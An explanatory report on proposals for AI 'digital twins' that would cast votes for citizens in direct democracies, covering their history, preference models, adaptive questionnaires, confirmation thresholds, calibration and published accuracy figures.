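# AI systems that vote for citizens in direct democracy: autonomy, distortion and the right to audit

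## What does it mean for a machine to vote in a citizen's place?

In a direct democracy, citizens vote on laws or policies themselves instead of leaving the decision to elected representatives. Each proposal they vote on is called a ballot measure. Switzerland and California both hold many such votes alongside ordinary elections. *IA et Démocratie* (Smith, Carrard et al., 2021), a concept note by students at the University of Geneva, describes how a measure reaches the ballot in the canton of Geneva. Citizens who want a new law can launch a popular initiative, which needs signatures from 2% of the population within four months, or 3% if it would change the constitution. Citizens who object to a law the cantonal parliament has just passed can force a referendum with signatures from 2% within forty days.

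A voting agent would take over the last step, the vote itself. The citizen answers a questionnaire about politics, and the software uses the answers to model their preferences. When a new measure comes up, the software predicts whether the citizen would vote yes or no and casts that vote for them. Much of the literature calls the model a digital twin, meaning that it represents one particular person and answers or chooses as that person would.

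### Too many questions, too little time

The argument for voting agents starts from citizens' shortage of time. Expatica's *Artificial intelligence’s march to the ballot box* notes that Swiss citizens vote several times a year, often on complex issues. Smith and colleagues, citing the political scientists Sciarini and Tresch, report that more than 60% of citizens vote in between two and nine of every ten ballots. This figure doesn't distinguish people who skip a vote because they lack the time to read up on a measure from those who don't care about the outcome. An agent that votes whenever its owner is silent would treat both groups the same way.

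César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, which answers questions about his own version of the idea, gives two examples of low participation online. Decide Madrid let residents of a city of millions vote on public investment, including EUR 30 million in the latest round when he wrote, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual had put questions about Senate bills to the public for more than a decade and collected a few thousand votes per bill. (The Chilean case is weaker evidence because senators decide the bills whatever the respondents answer.) Hidalgo concludes that direct democracy is held back by people's lack of time and attention rather than a lack of communication technology, and he expects participation to fall further with each additional vote.

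In Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*, the economist César Martinelli adds that the media increasingly focus on national issues, so citizens have read very little about the regional and municipal questions they face. Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) criticizes ballots themselves as bottlenecks that reduce a voter's many views to a few options. It describes a hypothetical AI system that would take in those views in detail and argue for specific policies on the voter's behalf.

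### Degrees of delegation

Proposals differ in how much the citizen hands over. A useful test is what happens when the citizen does nothing.

| Degree of delegation | What the software does | If the citizen does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the measure or recommends a vote | No vote |
| Suggested vote | Fills in yes or no and waits for confirmation | No vote |
| Vote unless the citizen objects | Announces its choice, waits, then casts it | The software's choice counts |
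| Vote without consultation | Chooses and casts | The software's choice counts |

Voting advice applications are already common. They compare a user's answers with the positions of parties or candidates and recommend a match, but they do not cast votes. According to Expatica, hundreds of thousands of EU voters used one from the think tank Vote Watch Europe in 2019.

The large change comes when silence counts as consent instead of abstention. Smith and colleagues describe this as a shift from opt-in to opt-out and illustrate it with three scenarios for Geneva, which concern signatures for initiatives and referendums rather than votes. In the first, the software tells citizens about signature drives that match their interests and supplies equal amounts of material for and against. In the second, it proposes a signature and asks for consent, with a final question tailored to the person. A farmer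 about to sign an initiative against synthetic pesticides, for example, would read that the farm's yields might fall. In the third, a digital double signs by itself, and citizens who want time to intervene have to switch on a delay.

The students recommend the second scenario because it requires consent before every legally binding act. They call the third paradoxical because it maximises participation while the citizen withdraws from the process. Their reasoning applies more strongly to votes than to signatures, since a mistaken vote counts towards the law, whereas a mistaken signature only helps to trigger a vote in which everyone can still take part.

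Directness is easy to confuse with machine power. Directness is the extent to which citizens' votes decide measures without a representative. Machine power is the share of the choice that software makes. A referendum in which AI agents vote without consulting citizens is formally as direct as one with paper ballots, but software makes nearly all of the choice rather than none of it.

Hidalgo uses an extreme case to show that directness alone is a poor guide. If every citizen's twin ran the same algorithm, which copied the votes of the member of congress for that citizen's district, every citizen would "vote" on every bill, but the result would be the representative democracy that already exists. He describes augmented democracy as a dial, which a society could set to give the twins anywhere from one decision in a million to most decisions.

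### Where the idea comes from

The idea of software agents as political representatives is older than the current technology. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces it to work by Cabri and colleagues in 2005 and by Hilbert in 2007. Hidalgo proposed the version in which each citizen has a personal twin. He dates it to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018 and presented it in a TED talk the same year.

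In Hidalgo's design, the twin predicts how its user would vote on a bill before the national parliament. It uses surveys, the user's corrections when it predicts wrongly and, if the user agrees, data on reading habits, purchases and social media activity. Users keep their data in personal stores and choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, which they can leave at any time. Hidalgo intends this to prevent one company from holding data on everyone's politics, though he concedes that distributed systems are harder to update than a central platform. Each prediction stays private to its user, but the system can publish totals.

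Hidalgo wanted these systems to be unofficial and non-binding, and he did not think the technology was ready. Press accounts tend to present his idea as more radical. Swissinfo credits him with the idea of replacing politicians with digital twins, but Hidalgo himself rejects replacing existing democracy and calls for experiments that people can learn from.

The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes how a University of Geneva research group put the idea to the public. The group interviewed experts between June and October 2020, held an academic conference that December, and turned the results into propositions that residents could comment on from April to June 2021. All the propositions were based on the assumption that a public body would run the AI and hold the data. According to the same page, Swiss voters rejected a plan for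 an electronic identity in March 2021 because of the role it gave private companies.

One proposition, the Canton of Geneva's *Voting (future)*, is close to a full specification of a voting agent. Before each vote, the twin sends its citizen a message on how and why to vote. The citizen can change the criteria at any time, correct the decision, verify afterwards that the twin carried it out, or "unplug" the twin and vote in person. The proposition belongs in the third row of the table, where the twin votes unless the citizen objects. The text does not specify how long the citizen has to object, or how anyone could verify a vote that is supposed to be secret. It also assumes that the twin will vote exactly as the citizen would, and this assumption needs evidence most.

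Jérôme Duberry, a researcher on the project, stated that assumption when he told Swiss reporters that if an AI were completely reliable and faithful to how people think and vote, one could ask whether a parliament was still necessary. He also warned that the algorithms could be biased because the people who write them are often white men in developed countries. In his book *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, which draws on case studies and interviews with 40 experts, he calls for a dedicated framework for assessing AI in dealings between citizens and government.

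The residents' answers are harder to establish. The flyer for the closing roundtable, the University of Geneva's *Quel rôle donner à l’intelligence artificielle dans la démocratie ?* (2021), mentions that citizens gave their views on eight uses of AI and that the results would be discussed, but it does not include them. Later evidence from the same region suggests reluctance. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025. They did not support AI making decisions in their place and asked for limits on its autonomy. However, the group was small and was discussing AI in general.

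*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports an experiment in which 746 participants helped to divide an AI safety budget in three ways: by deliberating with AI agents themselves, by having an agent represent them in a deliberation among agents, and by giving input to a single AI that reasoned alone. They most preferred taking part themselves, then being represented by an agent, then the single AI. No one cast a ballot, so the experiment is evidence of how people feel about being represented by software, and only indirect evidence about voting.

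Hans Gersbach, an economist at ETH Zurich, and Martinelli have since proposed a gentler arrangement. As Swissinfo describes it, the twins vote first and the authorities publish the non-binding result. After a public debate, citizens cast their own votes and can change their twin's preliminary choice. Martinelli compares the first round to an informed survey and insists that humans make the final decision. Swissinfo doesn't say what happens if a citizen ignores the second round. The twin's choice could lapse, which would make it only a suggestion, but if it counts as the citizen's vote by default, then humans make the final decision only when they take part in the second round.

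Liat Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further than any of these. Every citizen would have an AI agent as a political delegate, and together the agents would process and vote on each legislative proposal. Each citizen would decide how much freedom their agent has and when to step in, so a single population could contain all four degrees of delegation. Lavi mistakenly credits a very similar proposal from 2018 to Gudiño. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, credits Hidalgo with introducing the idea and describes his own work, much of it experiments with language models, as building blocks rather than a complete system.

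Lavi makes the proposal conditional on engineers solving the problems of error, bias and safety. Manipulated or careless majorities would still be a problem, so she wants separate mechanisms for legislative decisions of different orders, as constitutions already provide. Her most pressing worry is that someone with central authority would have to build the system, and its success would take power away from that person. She admits that she has no real solution to this, and argues only that a model nobody develops will certainly never be used.

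Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders brought the idea to a wider readership with *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They begin with an assistant that helps a voter decide. It needs to ask the voter about a new question only when their past votes and conversations don't make their position clear. "Far more speculatively", they write, voters could authorise the assistant to cast the vote. They expect AI political representation to come first outside government, perhaps in shareholder voting, and they warn that people who leave politics to proxies could lose the habit of forming convictions.

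They also imagine ballots with hundreds of items, which would make the safer degrees of delegation harder to sustain. Confirming 300 suggested votes at two minutes each would take ten hours. As voting agents make it possible to ask more questions, citizens become less likely to look at each answer, and it becomes more tempting to count silence as consent.

These proposals differ on what the agent is for. The Geneva twin should vote exactly as its citizen would. Lavi compares her delegate to a lawyer, who serves the client's interests and preferences but brings expertise that the client lacks. The difference determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a citizen would have voted yes after misreading a measure, and the agent votes no because it read the text correctly. The agent has failed by the Geneva standard but done its job by the lawyer's. Under the lawyer's standard, though, someone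 has to judge what the citizen's interests are, and comparing the agent's vote with the citizen's own can't show how well the agent works. This report uses "voting agent" in the Geneva sense, to mean a system that predicts one citizen's vote.

### Neighbouring ideas

An AI politician would represent everybody, whereas each citizen who uses a voting agent has their own, which acts only for them. Hidalgo mentions Sam, a virtual politician in New Zealand whose designers wanted it to learn the preferences of New Zealanders as a whole. When TED ran a Twitter poll on Hidalgo's own idea (47% in favour, 53% against), many people mistook it for a system that would choose a politician for them, which he calls very far from what he had in mind.

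Under the proposal, the vote still belongs to the citizen. The AI system gets no vote of its own, so using one adds no votes to the total. Schneier and Sanders discuss proxies that would speak for children, animals or future generations when people deliberate about policy, but they note that this would not give AI personas the right to vote.

None of the works discussed here reports a state that lets a machine choose and cast a citizen's vote. Geneva's twin was explicitly a projection into the future, Lavi accepts the label "speculative", and Gersbach thinks reliable twins still need considerable research. These works do not survey the world's electoral laws, so they could omit a small local trial. The Canton of Geneva's *Artificial intelligence in service of democratic integrity* (2026) announces a presentation by its chancellery on a more modest use of AI, the administrative task of helping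 to verify political rights.

### From answers to audit

A machine-cast vote would pass through six stages. The citizen answers questions, perhaps in an adaptive questionnaire, which chooses each question based on earlier answers. The system stores the answers, together with corrections and past votes, as a profile. A preference model uses the profile and the text of the measure to estimate the probability that the citizen would vote yes. If the model's confidence falls below a confirmation threshold, the agent asks the citizen; otherwise it casts the vote. Election officials count the vote with all the others. Afterwards, an audit examines the stored evidence of what the agent did and why.

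An error at one step carries into later steps and becomes harder to detect. For example, a citizen who misreads a question about rent control leaves a false answer in the profile. The model then predicts a no vote on a housing measure with high confidence, so the agent never checks with the citizen, and officials correctly count a vote that the citizen would not have cast. An audit of the count alone would not detect the error.

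## How does a system turn questionnaire answers into a vote?

A preference model can't infer much from one citizen's answers until it has data on how other people answer. Support for a higher retirement age helps predict a citizen's views on business taxes only if earlier respondents' answers to the two questions were correlated. Smartvote, Switzerland's most popular voting advice application, gets its earlier answers from candidates. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), candidates who take part must answer every question before the questionnaire opens to voters.

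A referendum has no candidates, so a voting agent would have to borrow politicians' answers from an election or start with almost no data. Recommender-system researchers call this lack of data the cold start problem. Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, tried to solve it by having the language model GPT-4 answer Smartvote's 75 questions 50 times as a member of each of eight Swiss parties. They then simulated an adaptive questionnaire with the recorded answers of 1,000 real voters from Zurich, using 30 answers from each voter to predict the rest.

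On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), a model without training data started with a typical error of 0.420, close to random guessing. A model trained on answers GPT-4 gave while imitating the parties, mixed in proportion to their election results, started at 0.315. The first model caught up after receiving data from 175 real voters. GPT-4's answers therefore mainly help the first users, and they don't help all of them equally. For most parties, more than 90% of GPT-4's imitations were closest to the average position of the party they imitated, but for the Centre party only 17% were.

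A profile should keep the citizen's original answers as well as any summary of them, such as a point on a political map, because the summary alone may lose detail the system needs. Sigfrid (2024), in *IRT for voting advice applications*, proposed a questionnaire that users can end early and a method that recommends the party closest to the user's position. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, object that positions alone are too crude to pick individual candidates. They put the accuracy of that approach at 16% even when users answer every question.

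### A position on a political map

One kind of preference model places citizens and measures on the same scale. Researchers call it a latent-position model because nobody observes the positions directly, and the model has to infer them from answers. The probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = s(a(t − b)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the citizen's position and b is the measure's. The logistic function s turns any number into a probability. A citizen whose position equals the measure's has a 50% chance of voting yes. The measure's sharpness, a, determines how quickly that chance changes as citizens get further from b. If a is large, most citizens on one side of b are very likely to vote yes and most on the other side are very likely to vote no. If a is close to zero, a citizen's position has almost no effect on their chance of voting yes.

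The formula comes from educational testing, where t is a student's ability and b is the difficulty of an exam question. Political scientists later used similar models to estimate the political positions of members of the US Congress from their recorded votes. The Zurich studies use a two-dimensional map, with axes that run roughly from left to right and from liberal to conservative.

Suppose a citizen's position could be −1, 0 or 1, and the system starts by giving each position a probability of 1/3. The citizen says yes to a question with a = 2 and b = 0. The system multiplies each position's probability by the chance that someone there would say yes, then divides each result by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A new measure has a = 2 and b = 0.5.

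| Position | Probability before the question | Chance of yes to the question | Probability after a yes | Chance of yes to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The system predicts the vote by multiplying the last two numbers in each row and adding the results, which gives a 0.52 probability of yes. A system that has to cast a vote would vote yes, although a probability this close to 0.5 is little better than a guess about what the citizen wants. A system with a confirmation threshold of 0.8 would ask the citizen first.

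If the citizen had answered no to the question, the probability of a yes on the measure would be 0.18. The system's 82% confidence in a no would exceed the threshold, so it would vote no based on a single answer. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the assumed values of a and b are right.

Asking more questions would not always raise the probability of a yes to the threshold. Even if the answers placed the citizen at position 1 with certainty, the probability would be 0.73, which is still too low, because people at the same position can vote differently. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit in a dataset of simulated diners. The diners choose between dishes with some randomness, so even a method given their exact tastes can predict only 66% of their choices.

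### Choices between pairs

A pairwise-comparison model learns from answers to questions such as "Which of these two proposals do you prefer?" The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a score u for each citizen or group of citizens. The probability that they choose A over B is s(u_A − u_B), where s is the logistic function. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.73 when A's score is higher by 1.

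To produce a vote, the model has to treat the ballot measure as a choice between the new law and the status quo. P(yes) is then s(u_law − u_status quo). Comparing proposals only with each other can't determine the status quo's score. A citizen may prefer a subsidy for electric cars to a subsidy for diesel cars and still vote against both. Some of the questions must therefore offer "leave things as they are" as an option.

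Each citizen answers only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 policy proposals. Each volunteer made about 33 choices on average, which covers about 1.5% of the 2,211 possible pairs. The model has to fill in the rest by assuming that preferences are consistent, or by using other people's answers.

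### Language models

An LLM can read the text of a measure, so nobody has to place the measure on a scale first. The simplest method is to put the citizen's profile in the prompt and ask how they would vote. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a version in which the LLM also conducts the interview. It writes each question based on the conversation so far, and an LLM then predicts the person's choices from the full transcript. The questions can be open-ended, so a citizen could explain that they support road tolls only if the money goes to public transport, a condition that a yes/no questionnaire would miss.

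The alternative is to fine-tune the LLM, which means training it further on examples of people's choices. Gudiño and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, the proposal the volunteer chose and the one they rejected. They included each choice a second time with the proposals in reverse order, because the order of the text affects an LLM's output. Their training changed about 12% of each model's parameters.

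The researchers trained the model on half of the volunteers and tested it on the other half. For each person in the test half, the model had a demographic description but none of their earlier choices, so it predicted what people like them would choose. Two citizens with the same description would always get the same prediction, even if they had answered a questionnaire differently. A voting agent of the kind discussed here would also need the citizen's own answers.

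Xu and colleagues note that LLMs often make poor use of a profile in the prompt, and that each added answer makes the prompt longer. Their system, VISTA, combines all three approaches. It compresses a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and scores possible answers with a Bradley–Terry model. It also uses the 32 numbers to adjust the internal activity of an LLM whose parameters stay fixed.

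On the World Values Survey, a large international survey of social and political attitudes, VISTA was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than an LLM that had the same answers in its prompt. But the two methods were practically tied on the survey's more contested questions, which are the closest equivalent to a referendum.

### Measures unlike any earlier question

The worked example assumed that the measure's position and sharpness were known. In practice, a latent-position model estimates them from people's answers to that same measure, and no such answers exist before a referendum. One could first ask a sample of citizens and use their answers to place the measure, but everyone else's agent would then depend on that sample.

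A more basic problem arises if the measure divides people along a line that the map leaves out. A ban on animal experiments, for example, might divide both the left and the right internally. The correct sharpness would then be close to zero, and the model would give everyone about the same probability of voting yes. An agent with a threshold would usually ask the citizen. The danger is that the agent treats the measure as an ordinary left–right issue and votes with unwarranted confidence.

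A basic Bradley–Terry model has no score for an option that nobody has compared with anything. Xu and colleagues avoid this by calculating scores from the text of each statement, so their model can score statements it never saw in training. But being able to score a statement doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. When they used 18 abstract beliefs about the world to predict opinions on medicine, science and risk in a survey of 858 Americans, the individual's own beliefs added only 2.0 percentage points of accuracy over baselines that left them out. If general outlook predicts specific opinions this weakly, a questionnaire about broad values will be a poor basis for votes on unfamiliar measures.

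LLMs are the most flexible in this situation but also the hardest to supervise, because they can produce a fluent answer even when the profile contains nothing relevant. In that case, the model may rely on its own leanings. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that LLMs' own positions were more progressive on Smartvote's general policy questions than on real Swiss popular votes. An agent tested on questionnaire items could therefore lean in a different direction when it votes on an actual measure.

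The Brazilian experiment doesn't resolve the matter because Gudiño and colleagues split their data by volunteer, not by proposal, so the training data almost certainly included the proposals used in testing. A proper test would keep whole proposals out of the training data, preferably ones on subjects the questionnaire never covered.

### Choosing the next question

A questionnaire long enough to cover every subject would drive people away. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 76% of Smartvote users submit the questionnaire incomplete, and 34% answer fewer than 30 of its 75 questions. An adaptive questionnaire is designed to get as much information as possible from the questions people do answer.

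The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer the model predicts with the least certainty. In *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice*, von Däniken gives the example of a user who opposes Switzerland's bilateral agreements with the European Union. This user would almost certainly oppose joining the EU as well, so asking about it would add little. The paper measures unpredictability with Gini impurity, G(p) = 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. Gini impurity reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.18 when p is 0.9.

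A weakness of this rule is that some answers are unpredictable without being informative. In the worked example, the question with a = 2 and b = 0 had a 0.5 chance of a yes before the citizen answered. A question with a = 0 would have the same chance, and therefore the same Gini impurity, because people at every position answer it as if by tossing a coin. But an answer to the first question reduces the variance of the citizen's estimated position from 0.67 to 0.41, while an answer to the second doesn't change it.

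A better rule is to ask the question expected to leave the least uncertainty after the citizen answers. For each possible question, the system calculates how uncertain it would be after a yes and after a no, then averages the two, weighting each by its probability. The system can aim to reduce uncertainty about the citizen's position or about their remaining answers, and the two aims can lead to different questions.

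### The Smartvote study

In a 2024 study, Bachmann and colleagues tested these rules on Smartvote data from the 2019 Swiss federal election. They started with 4,663 candidates, kept the 1,912 from seven large parties who had answered all 75 questions, and set aside 290 of them to act as voters. For the binary models, they converted every answer to a yes or a no, which discards the difference between weak and strong agreement.

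The researchers first compared seven ways of building the political map. Two came from political science, and the others were statistical or machine-learning methods, including neural networks. When the researchers hid some of the yes/no answers, the best models recovered 77.4% of them on average, compared with 66.3% for using each question's average answer. The weakest model recovered 74.5%, so the choice of map made little difference. They continued with IDEAL, a latent-position model that uses a slightly different curve in place of s.

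The questions were then ordered in nine different ways. One order was random, and three were fixed: Smartvote's normal order, its 31-question "rapid version", and an order that put the most divisive questions first. Two methods chose questions on which the most similar candidates disagreed. The last three used the probabilities from the map, either choosing the question with the least predictable answer or looking one step ahead.

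The researchers scored each method by counting how many of the 32 candidates recommended after each answer would still be recommended after all 75 answers. The best method looked ahead to reduce uncertainty about the remaining answers.

| Questions | How the system made its recommendation | Questions answered | Share of final recommendations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid version | From the given answers only | 31 | About 40% |
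| Rapid version | With predictions for the missing answers | 31 | 47% |
| Best adaptive method | With predictions for the missing answers | 9 | About 40% |
| Best adaptive method | With predictions for the missing answers | 31 | 74% |

Nine well-chosen questions worked as well as 31 fixed ones. Part of the improvement at 31 questions came from predicting the missing answers instead of ignoring them, but the choice of questions contributed more. Daniel Schwarz, a co-founder of Smartvote, told von Däniken that the platform planned to introduce an adaptive questionnaire, though he couldn't give a date.

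The 74% is probably too optimistic for ordinary citizens, since the "voters" in the test were politicians, whose answers tend to follow more consistent patterns. In a 2025 simulation by Bachmann and colleagues using real voters' answers, a system that began with no data found only about 43% of the final recommendations from 30 questions, even after it had learned from 1,000 people. That study also used a different election and a simpler rule for choosing questions, so the gap isn't due to the respondents alone. The real voters were Smartvote users, who are younger, more urban and more left-leaning than Swiss voters overall, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy*.

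More importantly, a system that recommends candidates well can still cast wrong votes. The list of candidates depends on 75 answers, so a few wrong predictions may barely change it, but a single wrong prediction on a ballot measure produces a wrong vote. A voting agent's look-ahead rule should also focus on the measures that are about to come up. In the worked example, the probability of a yes on the measure was 0.35 before the first question, and the answer moved it to either 0.52 or 0.18. A question about hospital funding might reveal more about the citizen's general politics but move that probability less.

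VISTA chooses the question that it estimates will reveal the most about a set of target answers. It stops when it estimates that the best remaining question would reveal only a small fraction of what the first one did. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire on average and kept 94% of the benefit of a full set of answers. Xu and colleagues report that standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

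LLMs could make question selection less dependent on a fixed list. Wang, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, train a language model to simulate a person's future answers, then use the simulations to find the question that would reduce uncertainty most. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, are more sceptical about leaving the choice to an LLM, because LLMs struggle to ask informative questions and to quantify their own uncertainty. In their system, a statistical procedure chooses the questions and the LLM words them. This worked better in their user studies than either component alone.

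Whoever writes the questions retains a good deal of influence. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that question designers decide which political disagreements enter the calculation at all. An adaptive questionnaire with no questions about animal welfare can't discover that a citizen cares about it, however cleverly it picks from its list. (The order of the questions might also affect the opinions that people report, which is a different problem.)

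### When to vote and when to ask

After the model calculates a probability, the agent compares its confidence with the confirmation threshold. Confidence means the probability of the more likely vote, so an 18% chance of a yes counts as 82% confidence in a no.

The right threshold depends on how the cost of a wrong vote compares with the cost of an interruption. Call these costs L and q. If the agent votes with confidence p, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)L. It should therefore vote only when (1 − p)L is less than q, or in other words when p is greater than 1 − q/L. If a wrong vote is five times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 0.8. For a constitutional amendment, a citizen might consider a wrong vote twenty times as bad, which gives 0.95. (The calculation assumes that citizens who are asked give the answer they really want, which may not hold if they are tired or in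 a hurry.)

All of this relies on accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of 1,000 votes it predicts with 80% confidence, about 800 should match what the citizens would have chosen. If only 650 do, a citizen who accepted a 20% risk of error actually faces a 35% risk. The threshold would not reveal this, and the agent would keep voting when it should ask the citizen.

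A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell supporters from opponents. If 52% of citizens support a measure, a model that gives every citizen a 0.52 probability of voting yes is one example. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would ask every citizen. To save citizens any effort, a model has to make confident predictions that are right as often as their probabilities imply.

LLMs are a particular concern. Xu and colleagues describe the raw probabilities that LLMs give to answer options as "poorly calibrated", and they corrected them separately for each survey question by comparing them with other people's real answers to that question. For a new ballot measure, those answers don't exist before the vote, so a voting agent would have to rely on corrections learned from older measures, which may not carry over. It's hard to know how well this would work, and calibration is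 hardest to check for the measures with the least precedent.

An agent can also be well calibrated across the population but poorly calibrated for some citizens. Suppose it casts 1,000 votes at 80% confidence, 900 for citizens with common combinations of views and 100 for citizens with unusual ones. If it gets 83% of the first group's votes right and 53% of the second group's, little better than a coin toss, it gets 800 right overall, which matches its 80% confidence.

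The 2026 study by Bachmann and colleagues suggests that this worry is realistic. They built an algorithm that estimates how closely a user's current list of recommended candidates matches the final one. It draws many plausible positions for the user from the map, fills in the missing answers for each, and checks how much the recommendations vary. Its estimates were off by 6.3 percentage points on average. The researchers attribute larger errors for some users partly to atypical answer patterns and relatively neutral opinions, both of which could plausibly affect predicted votes too.

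Their system also used a threshold, previewing a candidate's name only if that candidate appeared in more than 70% of the simulated outcomes. They chose 70% because it gave the best balance of correct and incorrect names for past voters, and they list the need for such past data as a shortcoming. A voting agent's threshold would also have to be set from past data, in this case people's real choices on measures instead of lists of candidates.

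Citizens are unlikely to notice a miscalibrated agent by themselves. In an experiment that began with 130 people from the canton of Zurich, the same researchers showed some participants an unaltered estimate of how stable their recommendations were, and others an estimate that rose artificially fast. The first group answered an average of 63 questions before stopping, and the second answered 49. When the second group stopped, their screens showed an average of 77%, although the unaltered estimate was 58%. They didn't rate the display as significantly less accurate than the first group did. The groups were small (22 and 17 people after exclusions), so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, an operator who wanted fewer interruptions could get them by inflating the displayed confidence.

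Testing whether an agent is calibrated requires citizens to record their own choices on many measures before they see its predictions. The test should then report success rates for each level of confidence and for different groups of citizens, as well as overall.

### Learning from corrections

When the agent asks the citizen a question, or the citizen overrules it, the system gets a new answer for the profile. A latent-position model uses this answer to update the profile in the same way as before. Suppose the agent in the worked example asks about the measure and the citizen says no. The system multiplies its current probability for each of the three positions by the chance of a no at that position, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probabilities change from 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59 to 0.16, 0.51 and 0.33, so the middle position is now the most likely.

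This treats the no as further evidence about a citizen whose earlier yes still stands. If the citizen instead misread the first question, as in the earlier rent control example, the system should delete the mistaken answer and start again from equal probabilities. The no on the measure then gives 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, so the leftmost position becomes the most likely. The same correction leads to different profiles depending on why the citizen made it, and the system can't tell which reason applies unless it asks. It also can't delete an old answer if it stored only the resulting position.

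A citizen might also have changed their mind, in which case older answers should count for less. Or the model might have put the measure in the wrong place, which is probably what happened if thousands of citizens overrule their agents in the same direction. Moving every citizen instead would make its predictions on other subjects worse.

LLM-based agents are harder to correct reliably. An agent that reads the profile from its prompt can receive the correction there, but may not give it enough weight. A fine-tuned model must be trained again before the correction changes its parameters. VISTA is simpler to update with new answers because it recalculates the citizen's 32 numbers without changing the language model.

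Other people's corrections can also change a citizen's predicted vote. In the 2025 simulation, Bachmann and colleagues refitted the statistical model after every five users. A live voting agent that did the same could change its prediction for a citizen who had answered no new questions, because other people's answers had changed the model. A citizen could check their profile on Monday and see a predicted no, then have the agent vote yes on Sunday even though the profile had not changed.

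## How often does the predicted vote match the citizen's own choice?

Published accuracy figures for predicting one person's political choices mostly fall between 69% and 82%. They come from surveys, interviews and policy comparisons rather than referendums, and several look much less impressive when compared with the accuracy of a simple guess.

### The Brazilian experiment

The 267 volunteers in the experiment by Gudiño and colleagues chose between pairs of proposals on a website called Brazucracia. One pair consisted of fighting tax evasion and further privatising state companies. The 67 proposals came mainly from the programmes of the two leading candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

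The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on the choices of half the volunteers and had each model predict the choices of the other half. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon a little over 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was right 50.8% of the time.

The models had only demographic descriptions of the test volunteers, not their answers, so these figures don't show how well a model could distinguish between two young left-wing graduates in Rio de Janeiro who had both filled in a questionnaire. In a separate exercise, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's choices, but they reported only how much this improved the estimated ranking of proposals for the whole group.

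The researchers compared the LLMs with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They split the comparison by the volunteer's politics and by the programme of the chosen proposal, which gives four cases per model and 24 in total. The LLMs were more accurate than the rule in 21 of them. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals, every LLM predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, against 71% for the rule. The other three cases all involved left-wing volunteers who chose one of Bolsonaro's proposals.

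The party-line rule gives no prediction when both proposals come from the same programme. The LLMs still got 65% to 77% of those choices right, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty, but it may just have been which proposals are popular overall. If 70% of volunteers preferred cheaper medicines to green bonds, whatever their politics, a model that always picked the medicines would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. Always picking the more popular proposal in each pair would be a tougher benchmark than the party line.

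The order of the options also affected the models' choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon chose the same proposal in more than 70% of cases when the researchers swapped the order. The other models, including the most accurate one, were less consistent. A citizen would have good reason to distrust an agent whose vote depended on whether "yes" or "no" came first.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

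The popular-choice problem affects any accuracy figure averaged over many questions. A test might have ten yes/no questions, eight on which 90% of people agree and two on which they split evenly. Always predicting the majority answer would then be 82% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the two contested questions, which most resemble a close referendum.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after reading interviews with people, predicted their initially stated positions on several policies correctly 82% of the time on average. Without the size of the majority on each policy, it's impossible to tell how much of this accuracy reflects knowledge of the individuals, since predicting the majority position for everyone could also give a high match rate.

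People also change some of their answers when researchers repeat a survey two weeks later, because they changed their minds, misread a question or never had a firm view. Many studies therefore divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. If a model matches 72% of answers and people repeat 80% of theirs, the normalised score is 0.90.

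This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes weak predictions look good too. A majority guess that is right 60% of the time would get a normalised score of 0.75.

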